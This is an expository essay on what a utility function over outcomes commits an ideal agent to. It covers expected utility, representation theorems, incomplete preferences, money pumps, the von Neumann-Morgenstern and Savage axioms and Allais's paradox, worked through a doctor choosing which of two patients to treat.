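# What a utility function over outcomes commits an ideal agent to

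## The model: a number for every way the world could go

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard theory describes an ideal agent by a single function, U, which assigns a real number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent chooses the option whose outcome has the highest U or, when outcomes are uncertain, the option with the highest average U. Economists use this description to model consumers and markets, and philosophers use it to state theories of rationality and ethics.

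Some readers of the theory think it requires a rational agent to be selfish, to pursue a goal single-mindedly, to judge right and wrong by results alone, or to add up everyone's happiness. Others regard U as a compact record of preferences that rules out almost nothing. We need the exact model to see what an agent commits to by accepting the description.

### Options, states and outcomes

The model starts with a set of possible world-histories. Each is a complete way the world could go, from beginning to end, including what agents do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides such a set in three ways, into options, states and outcomes. Options (or acts) are things the agent can do, states are facts outside her control that affect the result, and outcomes are the things she cares about for their own sake. In every possibility, exactly one act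 occurs, one state holds and one outcome follows. An outcome may be as specific as a single world-history or as broad as "Bob lives".

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Bob, each of whom will die without it. The drug works on Ann with probability 0.5 and on Bob with probability 0.7. The doctor's U is 10 if Ann is saved, 8 if Bob is saved and 0 if neither is. The relevant states are the facts about whom the drug would cure. If those facts are independent of each other, the problem looks like this:

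| | Would cure both (0.35) | Would cure Ann only (0.15) | Would cure Bob only (0.35) | Would cure neither (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Ann | Ann saved: 10 | Ann saved: 10 | Neither saved: 0 | Neither saved: 0 |
| Treat Bob | Bob saved: 8 | Neither saved: 0 | Bob saved: 8 | Neither saved: 0 |

The model starts with weak preference and defines utility in terms of it. An agent weakly prefers x to y when she finds x at least as desirable as y. If she also finds y at least as desirable as x, she is indifferent between them; if not, she strictly prefers x. A function U represents her preferences if U(x) is at least as great as U(y) exactly when she weakly prefers x to y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choice, while many economists identify it with choice itself, or with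 a disposition to choose.

Probabilities connect acts to outcomes. The expected utility of an act A is the average of U over the outcomes the act might have, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Treating Ann has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and treating Bob has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6. The doctor therefore treats Bob, even though she most prefers the outcome in which Ann lives. Ann's chance would have to rise above 0.56 for the doctor to switch to treating her. If two options tied for the highest expected utility, the doctor could take either.

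The formula works whether the probabilities are the doctor's own degrees of confidence, the confidence her evidence warrants, or objective chances. Decision theorists disagree about what "given the act" means when an act is evidence for a state it does not cause. That dispute doesn't matter here, because handing Bob the dose neither affects nor is evidence about whether it would cure him.

### Whole histories and final states

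U can score a whole history, not only how things end up (for example, who is alive when the day is over). Russell and Subramanian define utility this way in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), and their construction is a good example because every part of it is explicit.

Time runs in discrete steps. An environment has a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that fixes the next state from the present state and the agent's action. The agent receives a percept at each step, and an agent function f maps the sequence of percepts so far to an action. Running f in an environment E produces one complete sequence of states, which Russell and Subramanian write as effects(f, E). The utility function assigns a real number to each such sequence, so the value of f in E is

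V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)).

Where the environment is uncertain, the model averages V over the possible environments, weighted by probability. A perfectly rational agent is one whose agent function f has the highest average V of all possible agent functions. The maximisation is over whole ways of responding to the world, which include single acts as parts.

A score for final states is the special case in which U depends only on the last state of the sequence. In general, U can also depend on timing. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline mainly as a feature of U, since acting after it earns nothing. U can depend on actions too, though in this set-up only through their effect on the state. For one class of problems, the state includes a component that records the value of the action taken. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes actions directly, by applying U to a history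 of alternating actions and observations.

Suppose the doctor had promised the dose to Ann. A function on final states gives "Bob alive, Ann dead" the same number whether or not the doctor broke a promise, but a function on histories can give the two cases different numbers. If breaking the promise lowers U by 2 whether or not Bob survives, treating Bob has an expected utility of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−2) = 3.6. Treating Ann still has an expected utility of 5, so the doctor, using the same rule for choosing, treats Ann.

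In the 1995 construction, Russell and Subramanian describe U as external to the agent. U specifies the problem the designer wants solved, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. An agent can therefore maximise U without ever consulting a utility function, just as a ball can follow a parabola without solving an equation.

### What "ideal" assumes

An ideal agent has consistent beliefs. Her degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, so if she is 0.7 confident that the drug would cure Bob, she is 0.3 confident that it would not. Her preferences are also consistent, meaning that they satisfy the axioms of the theory. She works out the expected utility of every option instantly and without effort.

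An ideal agent can be wrong about what will happen. If the doctor treats Bob and the drug fails, she may still have chosen as an ideal agent would, because the expectation depends on what she believed when she chose. Her aims don't have to be good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable, so a doctor who wanted both patients dead could satisfy it perfectly.

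The model assumes unlimited computation, which no real agent has. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with tournament chess on a personal computer. A program could in principle search every line of play to the end and pick the best move in each position, but it would lose on time long before it finished. The perfectly rational agent function exists mathematically, but no program on that machine implements it. Russell and Subramanian instead propose a lower standard, bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a given machine can run.

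Real agents also have to simplify the problem. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the usual model in economics, wanted outcomes to include everything that might matter to the agent, and called a problem described that fully a "grand world". The doctor's table describes a "small world", since it leaves out the patients' ages, their families and the cost of the drug. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma reports James Joyce's view that relying on a small-world table is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to think the grand-world table would give the same answer.

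How much this weakens the ideal depends on what it is used for. Thoma distinguishes a theory that guides an agent through a decision from a theory of which decisions are rational. The model could be a sound standard for judging decisions even if it is a poor guide to making them. For example, a doctor who treats Bob by the rule of thumb "go where the drug is likelier to work" does what the ideal agent would do here, without calculating any averages.

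### How "utility" changed its meaning

The word "utility" has an older meaning that still influences the theory. Broome's *Utility* (1991) recounts that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it for a kind of usefulness, the tendency of a thing to produce pleasure or benefit, or to prevent pain. People who judged actions by that tendency came to be known as utilitarians. The economists who rebuilt their subject in the 1870s used the word for a quantity of pleasure, which they hoped to measure in units as physicists measure length. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* follows Ivan Moscati's history of what came next. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto treated the utility function as an index, a set of numbers that only had to put a person's preferences in the right order. Lionel Robbins then attacked comparisons of one person's utility with another's as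 unscientific, and in 1947, according to Quiggin (2002), Paul Samuelson showed that the theory of consumer demand could do without overt reference to utility. By then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already reintroduced utility numbers that represented more than the order of preferences, for choices involving risk. After a decade of argument, economists mostly settled on treating these numbers as a convention for representing choices, and no longer as measurements of a sensation.

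Bentham held that a person has reason to want a thing because of its utility, whereas on the modern definition a thing has more utility because the person prefers it. To say that an agent maximises utility is then only to say that she follows preferences with a certain structure. This removes one reason to think that a utility maximiser must be selfish. Thoma observes that if U measured the agent's own pleasure, it could never be rational to make someone else happy at one's own expense. This does not follow if U is an index of preference. A parent who would rather die than let a child die has a higher U for the history in which the child lives.

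Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, finds two of the older senses of "utility" still in daily use among economists. In consumer theory and game theory, utility is the value of a function that represents preferences, while in judgments of social policy it means a person's wellbeing. Broome thinks this double use has led economists and philosophers into mistakes, and advises against using "utility" for a person's good. "Welfare" is a better word for that. Some philosophers also read U as the strength of the agent's desires, and Broome has used it to measure which outcomes are objectively better, regardless of what anyone wants. The formula for expected utility is the same on all these readings.

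In the doctor's case, the 10 and the 8 represent her preferences, not amounts of welfare for Ann and Bob. They may have nothing to do with welfare and could reflect, for example, that Ann is her sister.

### Three claims with similar names

"Consequentialism" is ambiguous in much the same way. Decision-theoretic consequentialism is the condition that an agent ranks acts only by the outcomes they may lead to. The doctor meets it when she considers only the entries in her table and their probabilities. The condition concerns the structure of her preferences, not morality.

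Ethical consequentialism is the moral view that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome. An outcome can be better without the doctor preferring it, so her rational choice can be morally wrong even if her preferences are perfectly consistent. Her choice can also be wrong because of bad luck, since the classic version judges acts by their actual consequences. If the drug would in fact have cured Ann and not Bob, then treating Bob was wrong on that version, although it was the rational choice on her evidence. Philosophers disagree about which other theories count as consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* notes that some reserve the label for theories on which the ranking of outcomes is the same from everyone's point of view, while a broad definition includes even the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number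 of goats in Texas.

Utilitarianism is more specific still, because it ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. If the drug would give Bob fifty good years and Ann forty, and nobody else is affected, a utilitarian ranks saving Bob above saving Ann, which reverses the doctor's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, including that only pleasure is good in itself, that an act is right only if its consequences are the best available, and that equal benefits count equally whoever gets them. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent.

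Writers do mix up the three. Hibbard presents the case for giving an AI system a utility function as a case for "utilitarian ethics". The argument is that such a function can express any complete and transitive preferences, including preferences that encode moral rules. This supports having a U, but it doesn't involve summing welfare.

### Where a commitment can come from

When someone says the model commits an agent to something, the commitment can come from the form of the function, the axioms, the description of outcomes, or the interpretation of the numbers.

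Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So if U assigns a number to every outcome and describes a doctor's preferences, she can compare any two outcomes, and she cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This holds however "utility" is interpreted. If she finds the two rescues neither equally good nor one better than the other, no assignment of single numbers describes her preferences.

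Numbers for outcomes do not settle how to rank gambles, however. With the same 10, 8 and 0, a doctor who chose the option with the best possible result would treat Ann. Averaging is a further rule, supported mainly by a set of axioms about preferences between prospects (probability distributions over outcomes). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank prospects by the expectation of some U. Anyone who thinks a rational agent may break one of the axioms can therefore accept the numbers without accepting the averaging rule.

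Much also depends on what a modeller writes in the cells of the table. Adding the promise to Ann lowered the value of treating Bob from 5.6 to 3.6, although the function, the axioms and the probabilities were all of the same kind as before. The objection that the model can't account for promises is therefore an objection to a coarse list of outcomes, unless there is some independent reason to keep the list coarse.

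People usually bring in selfishness, morality and the general happiness when they interpret the numbers. The doctor might assign her 10 and 8 because she loves her sister, because she expects a larger fee from Ann, or because she sincerely believes that Ann's survival is better for the world. She would make the same choices in this case for any of these reasons. Turning her U into a moral ranking requires a premise about what is good, and making that ranking utilitarian also requires putting Ann's and Bob's welfare on a common scale. Even John Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known route from expected utility to a sum over persons, needs premises about how the two are related.

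## What it takes to rank all outcomes by one real number

Suppose the doctor can bring about any of several outcomes with certainty. U then only has to put the outcomes in order. Even this restricts her preferences, because their order has to match the order of the real numbers that U assigns.

If a utility function U represents an agent's preferences, they must satisfy the axiom of completeness: she can rank any two outcomes, if only as equal, because any two real numbers can be compared. Her preferences must also satisfy the axiom of transitivity, which says that if she weakly prefers x to y and y to z, she weakly prefers x to z. This follows because U(x) ≥ U(y) and U(y) ≥ U(z) imply U(x) ≥ U(z).

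For a finite list of outcomes, these two axioms are also enough. They guarantee that the doctor can rank the outcomes from worst to best, perhaps with ties, and number them in that order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as its first representation theorem, which is a theorem that any preferences obeying certain axioms can be represented by a function.

### Debreu's condition

World-histories can differ in quantities that vary continuously, such as the length of a life, and no list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can include every possible length. A set is countable if such a list could include all its members. In the 1950s the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a complete and transitive ranking has a real-valued U exactly when there is a countable set D of outcomes such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, she weakly prefers x to some member of D and weakly prefers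 that member to y.

To build U, we give the nth member of D a weight of 1/2ⁿ. For each outcome x, we add up the weights to get U(x), counting a member's weight twice if the agent strictly prefers x to that member, once if she is indifferent, and not at all if she prefers the member. If she strictly prefers x to y, every member adds at least as much to U(x) as to U(y), and the one between x and y adds more, so U(x) is greater than U(y).

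If the agent distinguishes only countably many outcomes, the whole set can serve as D, so completeness and transitivity guarantee that a U exists. Debreu also proved that a U exists for bundles of divisible goods if the agent's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, meaning that small enough changes to two bundles never overturn a strict preference between them.

### A complete ranking with no U

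Some complete and transitive rankings fail Debreu's condition. Suppose the doctor ranks outcomes by how long Ann lives and breaks ties by whether the treatment leaves a scar. She would not give up a second of Ann's life to avoid the scar. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

Let t be the number of years Ann lives, where t is any real number from 0 to 50. Let (t, 1) mean t years without a scar and (t, 0) mean t years with one. Suppose some U represented this ranking.

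1. For every t, the doctor prefers (t, 1) to (t, 0), so U(t, 1) is greater than U(t, 0). Between these two numbers lies an interval of real numbers that belongs to t.
2. If s is less than t, she prefers (t, 0) to (s, 1). The interval for t therefore lies entirely above the interval for s, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Pick one for each t. Since the intervals don't overlap, different values of t get different fractions.
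4. The fractions are countable, but Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, proved that the real numbers from 0 to 50 are not. There are too few fractions to go round, so no such U exists.

The doctor's ranking is complete and transitive, and mathematical objects other than single real numbers can represent it. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, gives each alternative a list of real numbers and compares the lists as a dictionary compares words. This requires no special assumption about what the alternatives are. Anyone who thinks a rational agent must have a single-number U therefore needs a reason beyond completeness and transitivity to reject the doctor's ranking.

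The proof requires the first good to vary continuously. If the doctor counted Ann's life in whole days, she could let U be the number of days, plus a half if there is no scar. A single U can represent an absolute moral prohibition in the same way, provided violations come in whole numbers and everything else together counts for less than one violation.

### Why only the order has meaning

When no risk is involved, the doctor's utilities of 10 for saving Ann, 8 for saving Bob and 0 for saving neither could just as well be 10, 2 and 0, or 1,000, 999 and −5, because any function that keeps the same order represents the same preferences. So it makes no sense yet to ask whether she prefers Ann's survival to Bob's by a little or a lot.

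According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, averages of such numbers are meaningless too. If saving Bob is worth 8, treating him has an expected utility of 5.6, which beats 5 for treating Ann. If saving Bob is worth 2 instead, treating him has an expected utility of only 1.4, so the doctor would treat Ann, even though both sets of numbers rank the three outcomes in the same order.

### Two careers and a small improvement

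Completeness is the more disputed of the two axioms. The mathematician Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). If preferences are only dispositions to choose, completeness follows almost automatically, since an agent who faces two options has to do something. It is much less obvious if preferences are judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

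The usual argument against completeness relies on a small improvement to one of two options. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, imagine Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Art offers creative freedom, while banking offers security and travel. Neither life seems better to her. If they were equal, an extra $1,000 in salary would make the artist's life better than the banker's, but it doesn't seem to.

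No U fits these judgments. If U assigned the two careers different numbers, Patricia would prefer one of them. If it assigned them the same number, the better-paid artist's life would score higher than the banker's, and she would prefer it. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because a small improvement to one career need not make her prefer it.

One reply is that one career is better or the two are equal, and Patricia just can't tell which. Tarsney and colleagues try to exclude this by describing both lives in full detail, so that she knows how each would go. She might still be unsure how much freedom is worth compared with security, but that wouldn't make her preferences complete. If her best estimates of the two lives' values were equal, the extra $1,000 would raise one of them and break the tie. The case suggests that she has no estimates that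 precise.

Another reply is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. On this view, either one career is better or the two are equally good, but there is no fact about which. A ranking that seems incomplete is then indeterminate between several complete rankings. This preserves the claim that any two lives are comparable, but it doesn't give Patricia a U, because nothing settles which of those rankings U should represent.

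Many philosophers also deny that rationality requires Patricia to have a view about every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most decision theorists ask only that she could fill in her gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement. Gustafsson (2022) defends the stronger requirement in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, so an agent doesn't need to store every ranking, just as a calculator doesn't need to store every sum. This answers the objection that completeness demands too much memory, but Patricia has already compared the careers and still has no view about how they rank.

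### A set of functions

The main alternative to a single U is a set of utility functions. One option counts as better than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher number. Two functions are enough to describe Patricia:

| | Artist with $1,000 extra | Artist | Banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that favours freedom | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Function that favours security | 2 | 1 | 5 |

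Both functions rank the better-paid artist's life above the ordinary one, but they differ on how each compares with banking. Patricia may choose any option unless another scores higher on both functions. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that this kind of model has foundations much like those of a single U. If we drop completeness from a standard list of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a set of expected-utility functions represents the agent's preferences.

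When chance comes in, though, the set can rank two gambles even if it can't rank any result of one against any result of the other. Tarsney and colleagues compare two plans for a pair of people. Under the mixed plan, a coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. Under the matching plan, both become better-paid artists if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. Suppose each function in the table scores a result by adding its numbers for the two lives. Both functions then give the mixed plan 6, however the coin lands. The freedom function gives the matching plan 12 or 2, and the security function gives it 4 or 10, so its average is 7 on both. The matching plan therefore counts as better, although the functions give opposite rankings whenever one of its results is compared with one of the mixed plan's.

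Tarsney and colleagues find it very plausible that one gamble can be better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. They also find it plausible that the matching plan is better, since it improves each person's prospects. These claims can't both be true if the careers are incomparable, which Tarsney and colleagues treat as an argument for completeness. Lederman proves a related conflict for a single agent's preferences. Someone who believes in incomparability can answer that the matching plan is better because of the chances it gives each person, which a comparison of single results leaves out. Tarsney and colleagues think that dropping the principle about results is the most natural response for someone with this belief.

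### Money pumps for transitivity

A money-pump argument tries to show that an agent whose preferences break an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening example, an academic chooses among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money.

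She starts with A. The dean offers her C in exchange for A and $20, then B in exchange for C and $20, then A in exchange for B and $20. She accepts each time and ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less.

An academic who sees all this coming can avoid it. She knows that she would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would lead her back to A with less money. She prefers C to that, and stops after the first trade. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. She holds A, and the dean makes three offers in turn, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

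1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

At the third offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. If she refused B at the second offer, she would therefore end up with C, so she would take B. If she refused to pay at the first offer, she would end up with B. She prefers A to B even after the fee, so she pays, although she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. She could decide in advance to refuse all three, but at the third offer she would then have to turn down C for A, against her preference. Gustafsson thinks that would be irrational, since her preferences already take account of everything she cares about.

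This argument covers only cycles of strict preference, but transitivity also excludes milder patterns. For example, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, yet prefer three to one. Gustafsson turns her preferences into a cycle by adding small charges. She would rather have three lumps for a penny than one lump free. If any charge breaks an indifference, she would also rather have one lump free than two for half a penny, and two for half a penny than three for a penny. She is then vulnerable to the same scheme as the academic. But if she has a preferential gap between two options, meaning she neither prefers one nor is indifferent, a small charge may not create a preference, so this argument works only if her preferences are complete.

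### Money pumps for completeness

Patricia could lose out in a different way. Suppose she holds an offer of the better-paid artist's career, and someone offers to swap it for the banking career. She prefers neither career to the other, so she may accept. If she is then offered the ordinary artist's career in exchange for banking, she may accept again, which would leave her $1,000 worse off than if she had refused both trades. Her preferences permit this loss but don't require it, since she could have refused either trade.

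Gustafsson tries to construct a case that does force a loss. Patricia holds the ordinary artist's career and receives up to four offers. The series ends when she accepts one:

1. Stay an artist and pay $100.
2. Stay an artist and pay $200.
3. Become a banker for free.
4. Become a banker and pay $100.

The argument relies on a rule of caution, which says that an agent should not refuse an option if refusing could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything better. At the fourth offer Patricia has a gap between the options, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her a banker who has paid $100, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to banking for free, so she would accept it. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between art with a $200 fee and free banking. She has a gap there too, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer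 could therefore leave her an artist who has paid $200, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to art with a $100 fee, so she accepts it and pays $100 for the art career she already had.

### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that an agent with gaps can escape all such schemes. His *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) addresses a common claim in writing on AI safety. The claim is that theorems show any agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by her own standards, than another available one. Writers use it to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

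Thornley reviews the theorems that these writers cite and finds that none establishes this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to a U and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem, a result about policies for acting on observations, does concern policies that another policy beats, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

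Thornley answers the money pumps with a rule that an agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. If Patricia gives up the better-paid artist's career for banking, the rule stops her from then taking the ordinary artist's career, so she stays with banking. In the series of four offers, once she has refused to pay $100 to remain an artist, she won't pay $200, and once she has refused a banking career for free, she won't pay for one. She can therefore refuse every offer and stay an artist without paying anything.

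The rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down x and now has to choose between y and z. She would have turned down x only if at least one of y and z was not worse than x. If y is worse than x, the rule requires her to take z. That would go against her preferences only if she preferred y to z. But then z would also be worse than x, by transitivity, and she would not have turned down x for a choice between two worse options.

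If the academic with cyclic preferences followed the same rule, she could not take C after refusing B, because she likes C less than B. She would have to keep A even though she prefers C to it. The money pumps therefore give an ideal agent a much stronger reason to avoid cycles than to fill gaps in her preferences.

In the comments on the post, a critic objects that theorems about losses do exist, and proves that an agent who can't be money-pumped has no cycles of a certain kind. The critic grants that the proof assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every possible swap. Thornley accepts the proof but replies that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic concedes that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but finds the definition odd.

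Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy, following one's plan unless one prefers to depart from it, and agrees that it would block the four-offer argument if rationality required it. But Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in dropping the plan, because by the fourth offer free banking is no longer available and Patricia's earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. This is a good objection to making Thornley's rule a requirement of rationality. It doesn't show that Patricia will lose money if she follows the rule, and following it never requires her to act against a preference.

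Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. Their example is two people who share a pizza and can each veto a trade. Suppose an agent prefers B to A and has gaps between A and C and between B and C. By committing to accept some trades from A to C and from C to B, with suitable probabilities, she could end up with B more often, A less often and C as often as before. The argument assumes that an agent refuses to trade across a gap in either direction. Patricia may trade in either direction, and if she follows Thornley's rule and knows which trades are coming, she can already make the ones that lead to an improvement.

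*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops the defence formally. Petersen's agent follows a plan only if she prefers no other plan to it, among those available now or earlier. Petersen proves that she never ends up with a plan worse than another she could have followed, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against her preferences. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a puzzle about a scuba holiday and a safari and also concludes that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

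A critic of Petersen's post objects that an agent with incomplete preferences picks a plan at the start and then acts as if her preferences were complete. Petersen replies that choosing a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. If Patricia chose banking over both versions of the artist's career, she could still choose the better-paid artist's career when she faced the same three options again. A single utility function U could explain this only if she were indifferent between banking and the better-paid artist's career. But then adding another $1,000 to the artist's salary would have to settle the choice, and it doesn't.

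## What maximising expected utility adds

We need to know how the doctor ranks gambles to tell whether 10, 8 and 0 or 10, 2 and 0 describes her preferences. Her ranking also has to satisfy two axioms beyond completeness and transitivity.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied preferences over lotteries, meaning prospects with known probabilities. The prizes can be outcomes or further lotteries. Completeness and transitivity apply to lotteries as they did to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the other two axioms in roughly this form:

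1. Continuity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
2. Independence: if she weakly prefers A to B, she also weakly prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C and p are.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) illustrates independence with a coin toss between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. If a second coin toss is the same but adds travel money to the Freedonia trip, you should prefer it, because one prize has improved and nothing else has changed.

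The theorem covers all lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued utility function U over those outcomes such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The proof also assumes that she cares only about final probabilities, so a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance at a prize is the same to her as a 25% chance at it.

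We can build U for the doctor in four steps.

1. Give her worst outcome, neither patient saved, the number 0, and her best, Ann saved, the number 1.
2. Find the probability p at which she is indifferent between saving Bob for certain and a gamble that saves Ann with probability p and otherwise saves nobody. Continuity guarantees that there is one. If it is 0.8, then U(Bob saved) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.
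3. Treating Bob gives a 0.7 chance that Bob lives. By independence, we can replace "Bob saved" with the gamble she finds equally good. Treating Bob is then as good to her as a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of saving Ann.
4. Treating Ann gives only a 0.5 chance of saving her, so the doctor treats Bob.

With more outcomes, the same replacement turns any lottery into one between only the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best outcome is the original lottery's expected utility.

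The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. We could instead assign b to the worst outcome and a + b to the best, with a above zero. Given her indifference, the number for Bob must then be 0.8(a + b) + 0.2b, which is 0.8a + b. This changes every number from U to aU + b, a positive affine transformation, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. With a = 10 and b = 0, we get the familiar 10, 8 and 0.

The ratios between gaps are the same on every permitted scale, so the step from saving nobody to saving Bob is always four times the step from saving Bob to saving Ann. Squaring the numbers would give 100, 64 and 0, which keeps the order but changes that ratio. Treating Ann would then score 50 and treating Bob 44.8, so the squared numbers would wrongly rank treating Ann above treating Bob. Whether the four-to-one ratio also measures how strongly the agent wants each outcome is a separate question.

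### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Savage derived both the probabilities and U from preferences. In Savage's theory, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. If the doctor would rather stake a prize on the drug curing Bob than on its curing Ann, Savage counts her as more confident that it would cure Bob. This inference requires that the size of the prize does not affect which bet she prefers, and that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. Savage's axioms include both conditions.

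The axioms also require that states can be divided ever more finely, for example by tossing a coin again and again. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the doctor would rather bet on Bob's cure than on a set of 716 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 717 than on Bob's cure, her probability for the cure is within about a thousandth of 0.7. Preferences that satisfy all the axioms determine a unique probability function, and determine U up to a positive affine transformation.

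The sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome should not affect which act the agent prefers. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain it in *On rereading Savage* with a race between three horses. Someone who prefers a bet that pays $100 if horse A wins to one that pays $100 if horse B wins should keep that preference when both bets also pay $100 if horse C wins.

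Savage illustrates the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys it. Pawitan and Lee point out that this example involves only two acts, while the principle compares four. The example instead supports dominance, the rule that an act with better results in every state is better. Dominance is much harder to deny than the sure-thing principle, so people's ready agreement with the businessman does not show that they would accept the principle.

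Savage's method also requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform. If the value of drinking lemonade depends on the weather, "lemonade in hot weather" must be a separate outcome. Since every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, the agent must rank an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this by applying both probability and desirability to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by the probability of each given that the proposition is true. For the doctor, "Bob gets the drug" again has a desirability of 5.6. Because the probabilities depend on the act, a smoker deciding whether to quit can treat her lifespan as uncertain even though smoking affects it. In Savage's theory,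 she would have to find states that her choice does not influence.

Jeffrey's theory replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom, that "p or q" is never better than both p and q or worse than both. So the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory. Joyce thinks a theory should allow this, since reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to determine a person's exact beliefs.

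### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that have troubled the theory ever since. In Gustafsson's version, with prizes in dollars, they are:

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

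Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. No U fits both preferences. The zero point of U is arbitrary, so we can set U($0) = 0. We write m for U($1 million) and f for U($5 million).

- Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires m > 0.10f + 0.89m, and therefore 0.11m > 0.10f.
- Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires 0.10f > 0.11m.

The two inequalities contradict each other, however much the agent cares about the extra $4 million. The table shows where independence fails. Gambles 1 and 2 have the same prize in the 89% column, and so do gambles 3 and 4. Without that column, gamble 1 is the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 the same as gamble 4.

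People choose this way because a 1% risk of getting nothing seems serious when they could have had a million for certain, but minor when they will probably get nothing anyway. Some defenders of the theory reply that "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is a different and worse outcome than plain "nothing". Listing the two separately in the table would remove the conflict.

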